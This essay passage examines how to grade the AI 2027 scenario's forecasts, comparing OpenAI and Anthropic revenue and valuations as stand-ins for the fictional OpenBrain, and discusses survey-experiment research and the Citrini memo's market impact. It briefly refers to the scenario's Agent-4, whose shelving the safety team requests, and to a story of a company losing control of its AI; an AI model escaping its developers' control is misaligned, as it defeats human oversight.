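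*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), which draws on a company filing, reports that Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and the provider's share as an expense, while for some of these sales OpenAI counts only what it keeps. If a customer pays $100 in such a sale and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and OpenAI records $80.

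This difference probably doesn't change the verdict on Anthropic. Its $81 billion would fall below $55 billion only if cloud providers kept almost a third of all its sales, including those it makes directly.

The valuations are also far apart. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $1.25 trillion in early November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

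A grader could always compare the invented company with OpenAI, with the best company on each measure, or with one leader chosen before looking at the results. Which leader they choose depends on what they mean by leading. At the start of 2026, a grader would have picked OpenAI based on revenue but might have picked Anthropic based on capability, because its Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly tripled the previous record on METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, according to the newsletter ExoBrain (2026).

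| How the grader chooses | Company | Annualised revenue (predicted: $55 billion) | Valuation (predicted: $2.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always OpenAI | OpenAI | Nearly $50 billion in September | $1.25 trillion |
| Best company on each measure | Anthropic on both | $81 billion | About $1.75 trillion |
| In advance, by revenue | OpenAI | Nearly $50 billion in September | $1.25 trillion |
| In advance, by METR's measure | Anthropic | $81 billion | About $1.75 trillion |

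Based on the autumn figures, the revenue prediction has come true for Anthropic but not quite for OpenAI. OpenAI will probably get there by the end of December, since it needs to grow by only about 10 percent in three months. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026), so it probably passed $55 billion in June, half a year ahead of the scenario.

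The valuation prediction fails whichever of the two companies the grader picks. Anthropic would need a share price of about $139, 43 percent above its first-day close, to be worth $2.5 trillion with the same number of shares. Lifland later gave the scenario's figure for December 2026 as $3 trillion, which would make the miss larger.

A grader who counted whole companies would get a different answer, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, was already worth more than $2.5 trillion in 2025. Dean's condition rules out counting whole companies for revenue, and it makes sense to apply it to valuation too. But Google's AI business isn't traded separately, so if Google took the lead, a grader would have to estimate what that business was worth.

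Even for a single company, the grader has to choose which valuation to use. In spring 2026, a reader of Second Thoughts argued from official figures that OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Lifland put more trust in private trading, where OpenAI and Anthropic were both valued at slightly over $1 trillion. The scenario had predicted $1 trillion for April, so Lifland considered valuation about on trend, while the reader didn't expect any company to reach that figure until the end of June.

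### Which rule helps the forecaster

Using the best company on each measure helps a forecaster who predicts that a figure will reach some level, because the best result can't be lower than the result for a company chosen in advance. It can also combine figures from companies that have little in common. If one company had revenue of $60 billion and a valuation of $1 trillion, and another had revenue of $20 billion and a valuation of $2.6 trillion, the revenue and valuation predictions would both come true although neither company looked like OpenBrain.

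In autumn 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on both measures, so this problem didn't arise. But the rule would still have switched from OpenAI to Anthropic during the year. The highest run rate rose about fourfold, from $20 billion to $81 billion. OpenAI's run rate had grown two and a half times by September, and Anthropic's grew ninefold by November. The scenario's figures imply that revenue would roughly triple, from $18 billion to $55 billion. A grader checking whether revenue is growing faster than predicted would get a different answer depending on whether they used the highest run rate, OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

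The result also depends on whether the grader rewards reaching a figure or being close to it. Anthropic's $81 billion is 47 percent above the forecast of $55 billion, while OpenAI's $50 billion is 9 percent below it. If the forecast was a best guess, it looks more accurate when compared with OpenAI, although it looks more successful when compared with Anthropic. An overshoot matters because someone who underestimates how fast AI companies will grow may also underestimate how soon they can afford more chips.

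Choosing one leader in advance is the fairest of the three rules, because the grader can't change companies after seeing the results. It also suits a forecast about the leading company better than always using OpenAI, since *AI 2027* never claims that OpenAI will stay in the lead. But the grader also has to write down how and when to pick the leader. A grader who waited until October and used Epoch AI's index would have found OpenAI and Anthropic tied.

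### A whole year's revenue

The Manifold market uses a different measure of revenue, which makes the choice of company matter more. Its question is whether OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 exceeds $45 billion. In October 2025, the creator specified that this means total revenue from 1 January to 31 December, not the run rate at the end of the year. Traders at one point put the chance of revenue exceeding $45 billion at 70 percent.

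A fast-growing company's revenue for a year is far below its run rate at the end of that year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), about half its run rate at the end of the year. The same filing gives revenue of $11.5 billion for one quarter of 2026. This was probably the second quarter, because $11.5 billion a quarter is $46 billion a year, close to the run rate reported for May.

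The table gives rough estimates for all of 2026. Only Anthropic's second quarter and OpenAI's third are reported revenue. The rest come from run rates, assuming Anthropic stays at $81 billion to the end of the year and OpenAI rises steadily to the $70 billion it expects.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $7 billion |
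| Third | $16 billion | $10 billion |
| Fourth | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | About $52 billion | About $37 billion |

Anthropic would pass $45 billion and OpenAI would fall well short. OpenAI would need more than $22 billion in fourth-quarter revenue to get there, over twice its third-quarter revenue. The question's creator could therefore settle it either way, depending on which company counts as the leader. Some of the gap exists because the two companies count partner sales differently. If cloud providers kept 15 percent of Anthropic's total, its revenue by OpenAI's method would be about $44 billion, and neither company would pass.

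The target is also uncertain. The creator took the $45 billion figure from *AI 2027*, and Dean's supplement has the same number, but the scenario's panel of figures for 2026 shows $35 billion. On these estimates, both companies would pass the lower target.

### How people fill in the missing details

A grader at least has to say which real company is standing in for OpenBrain, but an ordinary reader may picture one without noticing and judge the story by what that company is like.

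Political scientists have studied a similar problem in survey experiments, where researchers randomly give people slightly different versions of a short story, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. The story might be about an unnamed country that is building nuclear weapons, and the researchers might change whether it is a democracy.

Ryan Brutger and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, used a range of survey experiments to test how much it matters whether a story is abstract or realistic. They separated three things that researchers often change together: whether people are told the situation is hypothetical, whether the actors are real, and how much background the story includes. Calling a situation hypothetical made no substantial difference to the results. Adding background detail weakened the effect the researchers were testing. The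 actors' identity changed the results only when it was especially salient.

If readers of AI scenarios respond in the same way, a "fictional" label won't change much by itself. A real name would matter most when people already have strong feelings about the company or the person who runs it. Many people have strong opinions about Elon Musk, so replacing OpenBrain with xAI might change their reactions more than replacing it with a company they've barely heard of.

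The result about detail is harder to apply to *AI 2027*, which is far longer than a survey question. Readers may forget any one fact in it, but they are unlikely to forget the company's name, because it appears repeatedly.

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey, 2018) examines what people assume about details a story leaves out. When researchers describe a country as a democracy, people also change their guesses about where it is. If people then become less willing to attack it, the reason might be that it is a democracy or that they imagine it in a different part of the world. Researchers can isolate the effect of democracy only if people's other beliefs about the country stay the same, a condition called information equivalence.

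Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey checked for this with placebo tests, which are questions about things that the change in the story shouldn't affect. They also tried three ways to fix the problem. Encouraging people to think about the situation in the abstract didn't work. Adding details helped only with those details and others closely related to them. The third way was to build a natural experiment into the story, so that something close to chance decides whether the country is a democracy. This could even out all the background beliefs, but it caused other difficulties.

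A stand-in company could have the same problem. When readers learn that OpenBrain leads the industry and has a document called a Spec, they may also assume that it has OpenAI's chief executive, investors and attitude to safety. The scenario's sentence about not singling out any company is a little like the encouragement to think abstractly, so it may do little to stop them. Saying that OpenBrain has 3,000 employees would stop readers guessing its size, but they could still guess how its managers would treat a warning from the safety team.

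Both papers are about political survey experiments that use countries and politicians, not AI companies. No published experiment seems to test an invented company in an AI scenario.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether readers treat an invented company as a real one. Each participant would read the passage in which OpenBrain's safety team asks for Agent-4 to be shelved, with the company called OpenBrain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or "the leading AI company" and nothing else changed. Participants would then estimate how likely the events were and say what the government should do. As a placebo test, they would also guess things the passage doesn't mention, such as whether the company sells advertising. If people who read about OpenBrain answered like those who read about OpenAI, the invented name would have made little difference.

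The researchers would need almost 400 people for each version, or about 1,600 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent support for government action. They could also ask people who had read about OpenBrain which real company they had in mind. The answers would be better evidence than arguments about whether OpenBrain is OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project could add the question to its website.

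### A memo from 2028

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small financial research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo written as if from 2028. In it, companies lay off office workers, spend the savings on better AI, and then lay off more. Companies also use AI to write their own versions of software they used to buy. As ExoBrain explains, the damage spreads to private lenders that financed software companies, then to life insurers and eventually to ordinary mortgages.

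The memo names real companies that would lose business. In its scenario, consumers' AI agents bypass middlemen such as DoorDash and Uber, and avoid the card fees that companies like Mastercard and American Express depend on. The main example in the section on lending is Zendesk, which makes customer service software. Investors bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, including $5 billion borrowed on the assumption that its customers would keep renewing their subscriptions.

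On Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by more than 1 percent. Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express fell by between 4 and 6 percent, and software shares reached their lowest level since April 2025. ExoBrain attributes these falls to the memo and rules out an earnings miss, a central bank surprise or a geopolitical event.

The memo probably had some effect, since these four companies fell by 3 to 5 percentage points more than the index and are in the businesses the memo describes. But investors were already worried. Earlier in February, Matthew Mish, an analyst at the bank UBS, had warned that tens of billions of dollars in corporate loans could default within a year, especially at software companies owned by private equity firms. He thought 13 percent of US private credit could default in an aggressive scenario. This helps explain why software shares were weak, but is less helpful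 in explaining the falls in food delivery and credit card shares.

The prices also can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the argument. If AI agents threaten DoorDash, they also threaten delivery companies that the memo doesn't mention. A better test would compare each named company with a similar one that the memo left out. If both fell by 5 percent, investors were reacting to the argument. If the named company fell by 5 percent and the other by 2 percent, being named may have added to the fall, although Citrini might have chosen the more vulnerable company.

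A share can fall 5 percent without investors believing the story. If it would lose half its value in the memo's future, investors would only have to raise their estimate of that future's probability by 10 percentage points to lower the price by 5 percent. Many experts thought the memo's timetable was far too fast. Mowshowitz called its speed of adoption "Can't Happen levels of fast", and the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that replacing office workers so quickly would take vastly more computing power than the world was using.

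Investors could act on the memo within hours because it named companies whose shares they could sell. They couldn't do that with Zendesk, which has had no public shares since 2022, or with OpenBrain. Naming OpenAI or Anthropic in *AI 2027* wouldn't have changed this, because neither was listed in April 2025. Anthropic is now listed, so a detailed story about it losing control of its AI in 2028 might move its share price. That is a reason to use an invented company, and it didn't apply when *AI 2027* was published.
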